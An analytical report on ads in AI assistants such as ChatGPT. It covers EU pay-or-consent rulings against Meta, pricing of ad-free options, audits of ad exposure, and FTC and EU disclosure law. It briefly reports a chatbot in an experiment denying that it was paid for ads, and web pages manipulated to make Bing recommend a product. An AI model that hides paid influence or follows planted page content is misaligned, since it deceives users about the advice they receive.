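European courts and regulators have been working on this question since 2023, mostly in cases about Facebook and Instagram. They use the term "pay or consent" for an offer that lets users either pay a fee or accept advertising based on their personal data. They agree that the fee must leave people free to refuse the ads, but none has published a formula for setting it.

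### What would a fair price be?

A fair fee might be one that replaces the ad revenue the provider gives up, covers the cost of the service, matches what users can afford, or is low enough that most people who dislike the ads would pay it. These standards can lead to very different prices.

Suppose the mattress buyer takes home $2,500 a month, clicks on two ChatGPT ads a month and costs OpenAI $1.50 a month to serve. Those figures are invented, but there is some evidence on what her clicks are worth. *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one known advertiser paid $1.72 per click. A click would have to cost only about $0.26 to give advertisers the same return as Google's search ads.

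| Aim of the fee | Calculation | Monthly price |
|---|---|---|
| Replace ad revenue at $1.72 a click | 2 × $1.72 | $3.44 |
| Replace ad revenue at $0.26 a click | 2 × $0.26 | $0.52 |
| Cover the cost of service | Invented | $1.50 |
| Stay affordable | 0.1% of her income | $2.50 |
| Allow a free choice | The most that half of the users who dislike ads would pay (invented) | $1.00 |

A fee equal to the lost ad revenue leaves the provider no worse off, so the provider can hardly call it unfair. But people whom advertisers value more would be charged more. If payday lenders bid heavily for people in debt, those people would face the highest fees for avoiding the lenders' ads. The provider could instead charge everyone the average, which for ChatGPT in August would have been about 8 cents a month, based on ad revenue of roughly a dollar per user per year.

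An ad-free price equal to the cost of service could charge users more than their ads bring in. At $0.26 a click, the mattress buyer's ads bring in 52 cents of the $1.50 it costs to serve her, and OpenAI covers the rest. If she had to pay the full $1.50 to avoid the ads, she would contribute almost three times as much as she does by seeing them.

An affordable price differs from person to person. By the same 0.1% rule, someone who takes home $300 a month would pay 30 cents. A provider doesn't know people's incomes, so it would have to approximate income-based pricing with measures such as lower prices in poorer countries or discounts for students.

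Whether a price allows a free choice depends on how people respond to it. If only 3% of users pay, the fee may be too high, or the other 97% may not mind the ads. To tell which, a regulator would need to know how many people would choose the ad-free version if it cost nothing, and how many of them would drop out at each price. Zappi's survey, in which 17% of free users said they would pay for an ad-free version, covers only part of this.

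ChatGPT Plus costs nearly six times the highest price in the table. That doesn't prove the price is unfair, because the $20 buys more than ad removal. OpenAI could sell ad removal separately for a dollar or two, but it has a reason not to, since ads on the cheaper plans can raise what people will pay for Plus, as in Ji and colleagues' model.

### Europe's "appropriate fee"

The idea of a fair fee entered European law through a dispute about data. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had ordered Meta to stop combining users' Facebook data with data from other services and websites unless the users agreed. Meta challenged the order, and a German court referred questions to the EU's highest court.

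Under EU data protection law, consent counts only if people give it freely. In July 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt* that users must be able to refuse data processing that the service doesn't need without giving up the service. Meta would have to offer users who refuse an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

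The judges didn't say what makes a fee appropriate or when one is necessary. Facebook had no paid version in Europe at the time, so they had no actual price to assess. They did address Meta's market power. SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find* explains that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but its dominance may make it harder for users to refuse, so the company has to prove that they consented freely.

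In November 2023, Meta began selling ad-free access to Facebook and Instagram in Europe for €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 on a phone. Anyone who didn't pay had to accept personalised ads. Regulators in the Netherlands, Norway and Hamburg then asked for guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators.

The board replied in April 2024 with Opinion 08/2024 on behavioural advertising, which means ads chosen from a record of what a person has done over time. The EDPB (2024) advises large platforms not to make a paid version the only alternative by default, and to consider offering an equivalent version without a fee. If they do charge, they should also consider offering a free version without behavioural ads. Hunton's *EDPB Issues Opinion on Pay or Consent Models* quotes the board's conclusion that, in most cases, large platforms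 can't obtain valid consent if people can only pay or agree to behavioural ads.

Mondaq's *ByteSize Legal Update* points out that the free version may still carry ads. It could show everyone the same mattress ad or choose ads based on the page being viewed.

A correction by the EDPB (2024) gives the example of a fee high enough to "effectively inhibit" a free choice. This is closest to the free-choice test in the table, so a company could fail that test even if its fee only replaced lost ad revenue. The Opinion isn't binding, according to Mondaq's *New development regarding the consent or pay models*, but it indicates how national regulators are likely to approach a complaint.

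### The decision against Meta

The European Commission had a stronger tool in the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for very large technology companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". Gatekeepers must get consent before combining personal data from different services, and they must offer people who refuse an equivalent service that uses less of their data.

On 23 April 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaking this rule between March and November 2024. Users could pay for a version without ads or accept fully personalised ads, but Meta broke the rule by not offering an equivalent version that used less data. The Commission didn't set a fair price for the paid version.

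In November 2024, Meta had already cut the web price to €5.99 and the phone price to €7.99, and added a free version with less personalised ads. Some of those ads filled the screen, and users couldn't skip them for a few seconds. A company can comply with a demand for a free option but make that option unpleasant enough to push people towards the others. The platforms in Ichihashi's model gain from annoying ads in a similar way.

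In December 2025, the European Commission announced that Meta had agreed to give EU users a new choice from January 2026. Users could share all their data and see fully personalised ads, or share less and see less personalised ads. The Commission said it would then gather evidence on how many people used the new option and what effect it had.

The UK has been more permissive. In January 2025, its privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance that allows pay-or-consent offers if the company can show that people consent freely. The company has to consider its power over users, the size of the fee, whether the core service is much the same in both versions, and whether it explains the choice clearly and builds in privacy from the start. In September 2025, Meta announced a UK subscription from £2.99 a month on the web, about half its EU price, and the ICO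 welcomed the change. Meta did not have to add a free version with less personalised ads.

| Authority | Fee | Equivalent service | Further option using less personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice of the European Union | "Appropriate", where necessary | Required | None specified |
| EDPB | Must leave people free to refuse | Required | Large platforms will usually need a free one |
| European Commission, on Meta | No price set | Required | Required, and the paid version didn't count |
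| UK's ICO | Must leave people a realistic choice | Core service much the same | Not required |

A low fee helps people who can spare £2.99 and want no ads, while a free version with less personalised ads helps people who can't pay, though they still see ads.

### Do these rules cover ChatGPT?

These rules concern personal data, so they don't give anyone a right to an assistant without ads. A newspaper can print a mattress ad beside an article on mattresses without knowing who reads it. An assistant that chose its ads the same way, from the subject of the conversation alone, might never have to offer a paid version under these rules.

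OpenAI's European launch comes close to this. OpenAI opened its Ads Manager to advertisers across Europe on 31 August 2026, after starting in the UK. According to Pogorelec, ChatGPT picks ads based on the current conversation's topic and the user's general location and device type. OpenAI will ask people to opt in before it uses their ChatGPT activity to personalise ads, and anyone who declines will still get ads based on the current topic.

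OpenAI's help page states that personalised ads are not initially available in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). So OpenAI didn't launch in the EU with an offer like Meta's, which made people either pay or let the company use their history to choose ads. The exception doesn't mention the UK.

If OpenAI later brings the opt-in to the EU and lets people who decline keep the same plan and limits, those people will have the kind of free alternative that the board recommends. If OpenAI instead gave more messages to people who agreed to personalisation, users would be exchanging their data for a better service, and the fairness of the alternatives would matter much more.

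ChatGPT's ads still differ from an ad beside a newspaper article because they can be chosen using what the user has typed. The mattress buyer may have typed that her back hurts, that she has $600 to spend and that she has just left her husband. Once OpenAI links that conversation to her account, it is personal data, and EU law protects the details about her health more strictly. OpenAI says it doesn't show ads near conversations about personal health, but its system has to examine a conversation to determine whether to withhold ads. The Meta cases don't settle whether choosing an ad based on a single conversation requires consent.

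Memory makes it harder to separate ads based on the current conversation from ads based on past ones. Suppose the buyer asks only for a good mattress, and ChatGPT replies that a firm one would suit the back problem she mentioned in March. An ad chosen from the text of that conversation would reflect something she said months ago. OpenAI seems to recognise this, because its help page lists "personalized model responses" among the information it can use for ads only when personalised ads are on. A regulator would have to check that the system excludes such replies when the setting is off.

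An assistant could also fall under the board's advice because of its size. According to Hunton, "large online platforms" can include companies that the EU hasn't designated as very large platforms or gatekeepers. A service with more than a billion weekly users worldwide is an obvious candidate. The Digital Markets Act, by contrast, would bind ChatGPT only if the Commission designated it.

### Paying with messages instead of money

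ChatGPT's free no-ads option avoids one problem with a fee, because even someone with no money can choose it. The user gives up some messages and tools instead.

Users who choose the ad-free option will find it hard to judge in advance how much they give up, because OpenAI's help page warns of fewer messages a day but doesn't say how many fewer. To the reviewer in TechRadar's *I chose ChatGPT's ad-free option so you don't have to*, an ad under a reply sounded mildly irritating, but running out of messages halfway through a conversation sounded much worse.

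Someone who asks two short questions a day may lose almost nothing by choosing the no-ads option. But someone who uses ChatGPT for hours to apply for jobs might reach the limit every morning, and ChatGPT would then offer to turn the ads back on just when she most needs another answer. In August, OpenAI lifted the cap on text chats for the ordinary Free plan, so people who chose the no-ads option were giving up more than before, even if their own limit stayed the same.

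We could call the lower limit fair if it saved OpenAI about as much as it lost in ad revenue. Suppose the mattress buyer sends 300 messages a month and serving her costs $1.50, or half a cent per message. If her ads would have earned 52 cents, OpenAI could recover that by giving her 104 fewer messages. If it gave her 200 fewer, it would save $1.00 and make 48 cents from her dislike of ads.

This method fails if her ads would have earned $3.44, because that is more than it costs to serve her. OpenAI couldn't recover that amount even by taking away every message. To check the real limit, an outsider would need to know what each free user's ads earn and what each message costs. OpenAI's announcements about ads include neither figure.

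A limit can pass this test and still make the service no longer equivalent. The board's Opinion accepts a version as equivalent if its only differences are ones that losing behavioural advertising makes necessary. ChatGPT doesn't need to know someone's shopping interests to generate a picture, so removing image generation would be hard to justify on that ground. The reason is presumably to save money.

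This doesn't make the no-ads option unlawful. In the EU, the ordinary Free plan has no personalised ads, so people can already refuse them and keep full service, and the no-ads option is an extra for those who want no ads at all. But if OpenAI required everyone on the ordinary Free plan to accept personalised ads, the only alternatives would be a weaker free service or a $20 subscription, and a similar offer got Meta into legal trouble.

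### Do poorer users see more ads?

People with more money can pay to avoid ads, so we would expect poorer users to see more of them. *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an audit by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, suggests there may also be a gap in ad exposure among people on the plans that carry ads. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) describe the audit in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* as an analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers.

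Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a study in which researchers created 91 accounts that posed as users from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial or ethnic makeups. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about one ad for every 35 conversations. The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's replies, and retail and information companies placed roughly 57% of them.

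Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to see ads. For every extra $1,000 in a neighbourhood's median household income, the odds of seeing one fell by about 2%. If ads appeared in 4% of conversations where the median income was $50,000, this trend would mean they appeared in about 1.5% where it was $100,000. Because the 2% is rounded, the 1.5% could be anywhere from 1.2% to 1.9%, and the trend may not be the same at every income.

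The audit found no significant relationship between race and ads, but the researchers warn that their sample was too small to be conclusive. The income result has a similar weakness because it compares only 91 accounts, although the 127,000 conversations make the ad counts for each account fairly precise.

The audit also can't explain the gap. Communicate Online suggests that the accounts may have held different kinds of conversations, that advertisers may have targeted some areas, or that the system may have assigned different values to different audiences. OpenAI uses general location, among other things, to choose ads, so a discount shop that advertised only near its branches could produce such a pattern without anyone looking at income. Researchers could narrow down the causes by giving every account identical questions and changing only its location, but they would still need OpenAI's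 records to separate advertisers' choices from the system's.

*From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of TikTok, found a much weaker pattern. It used phone price as a rough sign of income. Accounts on the cheapest phone saw 4,059 ads, compared with 3,771 on a mid-range phone and 3,817 on the most expensive one. Ads on the cheapest phone also offered bigger discounts, with a median of 45% compared with 20% on the most expensive. TikTok lets advertisers target users by phone price and "spending power", but liking and sharing videos affected the number of ads more clearly than the phone did.

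More ads don't necessarily mean more harm. The ads in the ChatGPT audit were labelled boxes, and a discount on something a person needs may be worth more to someone on a low income. But a poorer user could see more ads for things she can't afford, and the audit didn't track what anyone bought.

### What if ads pay for poorer users' access?

A defender of ads could reply that without advertising, someone who can't afford a subscription might have a much weaker assistant or none at all. On this view, this discussion is wrong to compare answers with ads to the same answers without them. OpenAI makes this argument when it says ads help keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week.

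Many users seem willing to accept ads in exchange for free answers. In Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83% of 409 people who used AI tools to find answers said they would keep using free versions after ads arrived. They were only predicting their own behavior, but the result is consistent with Pandora's experience, where few listeners left when it played more ads. A rule forcing providers to drop their ad-supported plans would take away something most of these people want to keep.

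It is less certain how much of that access the ads pay for. In the mattress buyer's case, $3.44 of ad revenue covers more than twice the cost of serving her, while 52 cents covers about a third. If advertisers who pay $1.72 for a click decide it is worth only $0.26, ads will fund much less free use than they seem to now. A free plan might also survive without ads, as ChatGPT's did until February.

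We also don't know whether poorer users receive a subsidy or help pay for one. They may see more ads, but advertisers may pay less to reach them, and the audit counted ads without measuring what advertisers paid for them.

The access argument is a good reason to let providers offer a plan with ads. It is a much weaker reason to charge a particular price for avoiding them or to remove the most useful tools from the free plan. A provider could keep the ad-supported plan for people who want it and still sell ad removal for about what the ads earn.

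Whether the choice is fair also depends on what people give up when they can't pay. If the ads stay in a labelled box, a user who can't afford Plus puts up with some clutter but gets the same advice as everyone else on her plan. If advertisers could influence the reply, she would get worse advice about how to spend money she can't spare, while people with $20 a month to spend could avoid that influence.

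## What must providers disclose about paid content in answers?

If advertisers could influence ChatGPT's replies, the mattress buyer could partly protect herself without paying for Plus, as long as she knew which parts they had paid for. American and European law prohibit companies from passing off ads as independent advice. But lawmakers and regulators wrote those rules with newspapers, television and search engines in mind, and no court appears to have applied them yet to a paid recommendation in an AI answer.

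### What would a reasonable user take it for?

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) explains how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies this to disguised ads. An ad's format is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about the nature or source of the message, and if this is likely to affect what they do. The FTC looks at the overall impression an ad gives, so an ad can be deceptive even if every claim in it is true.

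One of the FTC's earliest examples of ads that look like editorial content, from 1968, was a newspaper column that advertised local restaurants. The column described how the chefs prepared the meals and whether there was dancing, so it read like an independent review. The FTC suggested printing "ADVERTISEMENT" beside it in clear type. It had also warned that some ads copy an article so exactly that no label can stop them from deceiving readers.

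A format can break the rule if it misleads "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers, even if most people aren't misled. About half of Tang's participants missed the chatbot's blue "Sponsored" link, so a similar label would probably not comply. If a company targets an ad at a particular group, the FTC considers how ordinary members of that group would understand it. For an ad written into a reply about back pain, that group might be people in pain who have just asked for help.

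The FTC takes people's preferences as they are and presumes that a false appearance of independent expert opinion matters to them, so a provider also couldn't argue that users have no good reason to care who paid.

Some paid content needs no label. In its guide to native advertising, the FTC gives the example of a video game whose characters wear a certain brand of sunglasses. The game makes no factual claim about the sunglasses, so players probably don't care whether the brand paid. By the same reasoning, a company might lawfully pay for its brand to appear without a label in a chatbot's story. That reasoning doesn't apply when a user asks for advice on mattresses and the chatbot names a brand that paid, because the user will take the answer as a recommendation.

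The guide recommends labels such as "Ad" or "Paid Advertisement". It advises against "Promoted", which is ambiguous, and warns that readers may take "Sponsored by" a company to mean that the company funded the content but did not influence it. Labels work best immediately before or above the ad. Readers are more likely to miss labels below the ad or to its right, and Tang's link was at the bottom right.

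These documents explain how the FTC and its staff interpret the law, but they aren't regulations. The FTC would still have to show that a particular chatbot's format was deceptive.

### The lesson from search engines

Search engines are the closest precedent. In 2001, the campaign group Commercial Alert complained that seven companies were mixing ads into their search results. FTC staff (2002) recommended no action against the companies and didn't decide whether they had broken the law, but asked the industry for clearer labels.

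The staff distinguished between two things a website could buy. "Paid placement" gave it a higher position in the results, which the search engine should label. "Paid inclusion" only added it to the pool of sites that the engine searched. Paid inclusion could help users by giving them more choice, but if the payment distorted the ranking, the engine should prominently disclose the payment or its effect.

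In 2013, the FTC's staff wrote again to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones for shopping, travel and local business. The FTC said paid results should be distinguishable "regardless of the precise form that search takes now or in the future", which plainly could include a chatbot. In a cover letter to the specialised companies, Engle (2013) asked them to make clear if their results depended even partly on third-party payments.

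All this guidance depends on what users expect. The staff reasoned in 2002 that people expected impartial results because search engines had historically ranked pages by relevance. ChatGPT had no ads until February 2026, so its users have similar grounds for expecting unpaid advice, but their expectations could change. *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, from the advertising industry body NAI, describes these expectations as still forming and as an opportunity for companies to shape them. If people came to assume that every assistant sold its recommendations, a provider could more easily argue that an unlabelled paid recommendation misled nobody.

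### Europe's rules on hidden advertising

European law became relevant to ChatGPT's ads on 24 August 2026, when OpenAI was due to begin showing them in 31 European countries, according to B.T.'s *Reklamer i ChatGPT kommer til Danmark* (2026).

The EU's main rule is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under Article 7, a company may not hide the commercial purpose of a practice if doing so is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. This test is close to the American one.

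The Directive also lists practices that are always unfair, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that they affected anyone's decision. Two of them could apply to AI answers. One is using editorial content in the media to promote a product without making clear that a company paid for the promotion. The other, which the EU added in 2019, is providing search results without clearly disclosing ads or payments made specifically for a higher ranking.

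The second fits a chatbot better. The Directive defines ranking as the relative prominence a company gives to products, whatever technology it uses to present them. If the mattress buyer asks for the best three mattresses under $600, ChatGPT's order of recommendation looks like a ranking. But a court may not treat the reply as "search results" if the model wrote it without searching the web.

### Does the Digital Services Act cover ChatGPT?

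Article 26 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, requires online platforms to mark each ad prominently, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and explain the main reasons the user is seeing it. Platforms may not use sensitive data, such as health information, to profile people for ad targeting.

The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and distributes it to the public. Facebook does this, but an ordinary ChatGPT reply goes to one person. Article 26 therefore probably doesn't cover ads in private conversations with ChatGPT, though a court could disagree. Features for sharing chats come closer to the definition.

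ChatGPT may face other duties as a search engine. The EU has classified it as a large search engine because it has 159 million users, according to Дорошенко's article on a Ukrainian technology site, *ChatGPT заробляє мільярди на рекламі, поки ЄС готує для OpenAI «теплий» прийом*. If that is right, OpenAI would have to assess the risks of its advertising system and publish a searchable archive of its ads, with the advertisers' names and the number of people reached. Researchers could use the archive to study the labelled boxes, but they would learn little about steered replies unless OpenAI recorded those as ads. The classification wouldn't by itself bring ChatGPT under Article 26, which applies only to online platforms.

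The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law for problems such as manipulative design. The Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its annual work programme. The proposal would not bind providers until the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text, so the existing rules apply for now.

### Four kinds of paid content

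| Case | What the law probably requires | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ad under an answer | A label that users notice and understand | Very little |
| Sponsored sentence inside an answer | A clear label at that sentence | Whether any label is enough |
| Commission on a purchase | Disclosure if it affects the ranking | Commissions that nobody linked to the ranking |
| Model trained to prefer a partner | Disclosure of the partner's influence | What counts as payment, and which answers to label |

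ChatGPT currently shows ads in labelled boxes. Regulators have asked search engines to use this format since 2002, when FTC staff described labels such as "Sponsored Links" as a step in the right direction. The format is lawful in the US and Europe if users recognise the box as an ad.

In one of the FTC's examples, an online magazine publishes a list of the 20 most beautiful places to vacation, and a resort pays to appear as the twenty-first picture. The magazine probably has to label that picture, because readers would otherwise take it for part of the article. A sponsored sentence that promotes a mattress in the middle of an AI answer is very similar. A general notice on the provider's website wouldn't be enough, and neither would a disclosure that the user sees only after clicking through to the shop.

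A label may not always work. The FTC wants labels to stay with an ad when people republish it, so the Canva passage in the teacher's cover letter from Tang's experiment would need a label that stayed in the copy sent to the school. A provider probably can't lawfully put a paid passage in such a letter, because an effective label would ruin it.

The law is much clearer if a chatbot denies that anyone is paying it, as Tang's did. In 2002, FTC staff told search engines not to make any statement that might mislead people about how they produced a result.

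If a shop raises the provider's commission from 5% to 10% in return for the assistant listing its mattresses first, the provider has to disclose it. This is paid placement in the FTC's terms, and the EU law that added the rule on paid rankings mentions a higher commission as a possible form of indirect payment.

Now suppose every shop pays a 10% commission and no contract mentions ranking. The provider earns $120 from a $1,200 mattress and $60 from a $600 one. If it trains the assistant to increase revenue, the assistant may learn to recommend the expensive mattress. No shop has paid specifically for a higher ranking, so the EU's automatic ban may not apply. If it doesn't, a regulator would have to use the general rule on hidden commercial purposes. In the United States, the 2002 guidance suggests the provider should disclose the effect because payment is distorting the ranking. The provider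 might not know about the distortion unless it tested for it.

The commission can also come from an outside tool that the assistant calls. In 2002, FTC staff encouraged search engines that supplied results to other websites to discuss with those sites whether users would see the disclosures. AI providers could make similar arrangements with the operators of shopping tools, few of which labelled their ads in Pouryousef's tests.

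Suppose a mattress company pays an AI developer to train a model on more of the company's material, and the model then recommends the company's mattresses more often. The FTC's test for deception depends on what users believe and do, so it applies whether the payment influenced the model's training or a particular reply. Hiding the deal would probably be deceptive if the deal affected recommendations.

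Many real deals would be less obvious. A retailer might license its product reviews to the developer, with no promise of favourable treatment, and the model might come to favour that retailer anyway. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled that payment for editorial promotion needn't be in money, but must have a definite link to the promotion, which a data licence might lack. Even an honest developer couldn't easily decide where to put the label, because training on the reviews might have changed one mattress recommendation in ten, or only the order of the brands.

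### Senator Markey's questions

Senator Markey, who later introduced the bill on ads to minors, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI on 22 January 2026, before ChatGPT carried any ads. In his letter to OpenAI, Markey (2026) asked whether it had made, or intended to make, commercial agreements for advertising that would influence how ChatGPT was trained or what it recommended. He also asked what OpenAI would tell users if a commercial relationship influenced a reply, and how it would check that the disclosure worked.

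Senator Markey's office (2026) gave the companies until 12 February to reply. No replies appear to be public. When his office announced his bill on children and chatbots, it mentioned the letters but no replies.

Some of the companies have partly answered Markey's questions through other statements. Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude free of ads and paid product placement covers his first question to it. OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but this promise doesn't clearly rule out influence from a commission or a training deal.

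Markey also asked OpenAI how it would keep ads away from sensitive conversations. OpenAI's rules on sensitive subjects have kept changing, and *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that the advertising rules had changed four times since March. OpenAI could accept some health advertisers without showing their ads beside conversations about illness. *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* (Constantin, 2026) says the visual ads introduced in October have guardrails meant to detect emotionally vulnerable conversations. Users can't learn from an ad's label how well those guardrails work.

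### Investigations and state laws

American regulators have begun to investigate, but there doesn't appear to be a ruling yet on ads in AI answers. HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) reported in June that New York had sent OpenAI a subpoena for records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors. OpenAI said it was cooperating, and the investigation is not evidence that it broke the law.

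State legislatures have mostly dealt with problems other than paid content in chatbot answers. The Future of Privacy Forum counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, and restrictions on advertising are one of the many categories it tracks. Twelve states have passed laws on "companion" chatbots, some of which apply to a wide range of conversational AI. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found four common themes: disclosing that the user is talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises and limiting claims to be a licensed professional. A provider could meet all four without disclosing that it was paid to recommend a product.

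California has enacted new rules for companion chatbots available to children, including restrictions on advertising, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*.

Other new laws cover the use of AI to make ads. *Pennsylvania AI ads law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania will require labels on misleading AI-made ads, with fines of up to $3,000. Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'* describes a California law that requires ads to disclose AI-generated actors. These labels disclose the use of AI, so they wouldn't tell someone that a sentence in a chatbot's reply is a paid ad.

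### What a label leaves out

A label helps the mattress buyer give less weight to an ad in a separate box. If the ad is inside the answer, she can learn from the label that someone paid, but not whether or how the payment changed the answer. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a $600 mattress and labels it as sponsored. The label would be the same whether ChatGPT would have recommended that mattress without the payment or an equally good one for $400.

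A shopper who gets a labelled mattress recommendation could look for alternatives. Suppose she values the time and effort of searching at $30, and a search would always find a cheaper mattress if there was one. If one in five labelled recommendations is $200 more expensive because of the payment, searching saves her $40 on average, so she should search. If only one in twenty is, searching saves her $10 on average, and she should take the advice. The provider could estimate this share by comparing answers with and without the payment, but neither American nor European law clearly requires it to publish the estimate.

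Disclosure could also help people choose between assistants. The FTC (2002) letter cites a survey in which 80% of American internet users said it was important for search engines to disclose paid rankings. If an engine clearly disclosed such payments, 30% said they would be less likely to use it, 10% said more likely, and 56% said it would make no difference. These are only predictions, but they suggest that a company could lose users by disclosing more than its rivals do. A legal duty to disclose removes some of that disadvantage because rivals must disclose too.

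A vague disclosure requirement would be much less useful. If every reply came with a notice that "commercial relationships may affect recommendations", the mattress buyer couldn't tell which replies to doubt. Salvi's book experiment suggests that even a precise label may not be enough.

Besides labeling paid content, a provider could let users see an unpaid version of the reply. For a sponsored sentence or a paid ranking, it could run the same model again with the ad or the commission removed. The two replies might differ partly by chance, so one comparison wouldn't prove much, but users would at least see a recommendation that no one had paid for. If the payment had influenced the model's training, running it again wouldn't help. The provider would need a second model trained without that influence, which it may never have built.

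## How could a promise to keep ads out of answers be enforced?

If ChatGPT offered the mattress buyer an unpaid version of its reply, she would have to trust OpenAI's claim that no one had paid for it, just as she already has to trust its promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

A promise to keep ads out of answers helps a provider win users. Once people rely on the answers, the provider can earn more by letting advertisers influence the answers a little, and few users will notice. Economists call this a commitment problem. Users would trust the provider more if it could bind itself to keep the promise, which making the promise doesn't do on its own.

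Zoë Hitzig, an economist who spent two years at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026, the week ChatGPT began testing ads. She explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later ones wouldn't, because the ad business gives the company strong reasons to override its own rules.

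Suppose ChatGPT's ads bring in $3 billion a year, and steering answers toward advertisers would add 20%, or $600 million. If getting caught would cost OpenAI $5 billion in lost customers and penalties, steering is profitable whenever the chance of getting caught that year is below 12%. (The 20% and the $5 billion are invented.) To prevent steering, an enforcer has to make getting caught more likely or more expensive, or reduce what the provider gains from steering.

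An honest provider should want enforcement too, because a dishonest rival can make the same promise. Users who can't tell the two providers apart may then ignore good advice from both.

### OpenAI's five principles

OpenAI set out five principles when it began its ad test.

| Principle | What OpenAI promised | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Ads help pay for wider access to AI | How much of the money goes to free users |
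| Answer independence | Ads don't influence answers, and are labelled and separate from them | Commissions and training deals |
| Conversation privacy | Advertisers don't see chats, memories or personal details | How much OpenAI itself uses chats to pick ads |
| Choice and control | Users can dismiss ads, delete their ad data and manage personalisation | What it costs to avoid ads altogether |
| Long-term value | Ads become more relevant while staying separate from answers | Who judges whether they help |

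OpenAI says that its answers will always be independent, that conversations will always be private, and that users will always have meaningful control. But it also plans to add "formats, objectives and buying models" and new ways for businesses to interact with users. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) suggests that this plan leaves a large loophole, and notes that Google and Facebook also started with modest ads.

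OpenAI could keep its promise and still expose users to more persuasion through a new ad format. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. The mattress buyer can click an ad and start a conversation with an agent that the shop sponsors. OpenAI's promise covers only ChatGPT's own answers, so it doesn't limit how hard the agent can push the shop's mattresses. OpenAI bans ads that imitate ChatGPT's look or voice closely enough to mislead people, which should help her recognize that she is talking to the shop's agent.

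OpenAI has already relaxed its February rule against ads near sensitive or regulated topics, which it never described as permanent. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), it stopped blocking ads near medical, legal and financial advice by default in April. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reported in August that the February announcement still had the old wording, although OpenAI had updated the page three times. OpenAI disclosed the change, but a user who read only the announcement would misunderstand the rule. The policies still rule out ads in conversations about a user's own sensitive health condition, and the November version also names grief and serious financial hardship.

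Subscribers have limited protection as well. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI promised always to offer an ad-free plan but left open the possibility of ads on more of its paid plans. OpenAI could put ads on the $20 Plus plan and still keep that promise, as long as Pro had none.

### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic made a broader promise in February. *Claude is a space to think* says that users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers won't influence Claude's responses, and that the responses won't contain product placements users didn't ask for.

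Anthropic argues that even ads in a box separate from the answers would give it a reason to keep people chatting longer, when the most useful conversation might be short. It also expects advertising incentives to grow once a company builds them into its revenue targets. It admits that ads people choose to see might avoid some of these problems.

Anthropic's pledge to keep ads out of Claude's answers leaves the company room to change its approach, though it says it would be transparent about its reasons. The company also wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings for users. It says users rather than advertisers should initiate these, but doesn't mention whether it would take a commission.

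Anthropic can't promise that sellers won't influence Claude through the web pages it reads. Qiu and Mei describe an experiment in which manipulated pages made Microsoft's Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a product.

### What would it cost to break them?

| Way to go back on the promise | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Put a labelled ad beside an answer | Already allowed | Users would notice at once |
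| Let advertisers steer answers | Already has the advertisers, and users would struggle to notice | Would have to recruit advertisers first, but users would struggle to notice |
| Take commissions on purchases | Promise unclear | Pledge unclear |
| Announce a change of policy | Contradicts what OpenAI said would always be true | Allowed if Anthropic explains why |

Anthropic's pledge is easier to check because anyone can spot an ad box, and a single screenshot would prove a breach. A reversal would also embarrass the company, which promoted the pledge in a Super Bowl commercial, according to Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026).

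Keeping the pledge is also cheaper for Anthropic than it would be for OpenAI. Hitzig notes that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy. At ChatGPT's December rate of about $2.50 a year per weekly user, an assistant with 50 million users (an invented figure) would give up about $125 million a year in ad revenue. The lower cost makes the pledge more believable for now, but Anthropic would have more to gain from ads if Claude became as popular as ChatGPT.

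The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is smaller for secret steering, because users can't see it in either company's assistant. But OpenAI already has more than 100,000 advertisers it could sell influence to, while Anthropic would have to build an ad business, which employees and advertisers could expose.

### Suing over a broken promise

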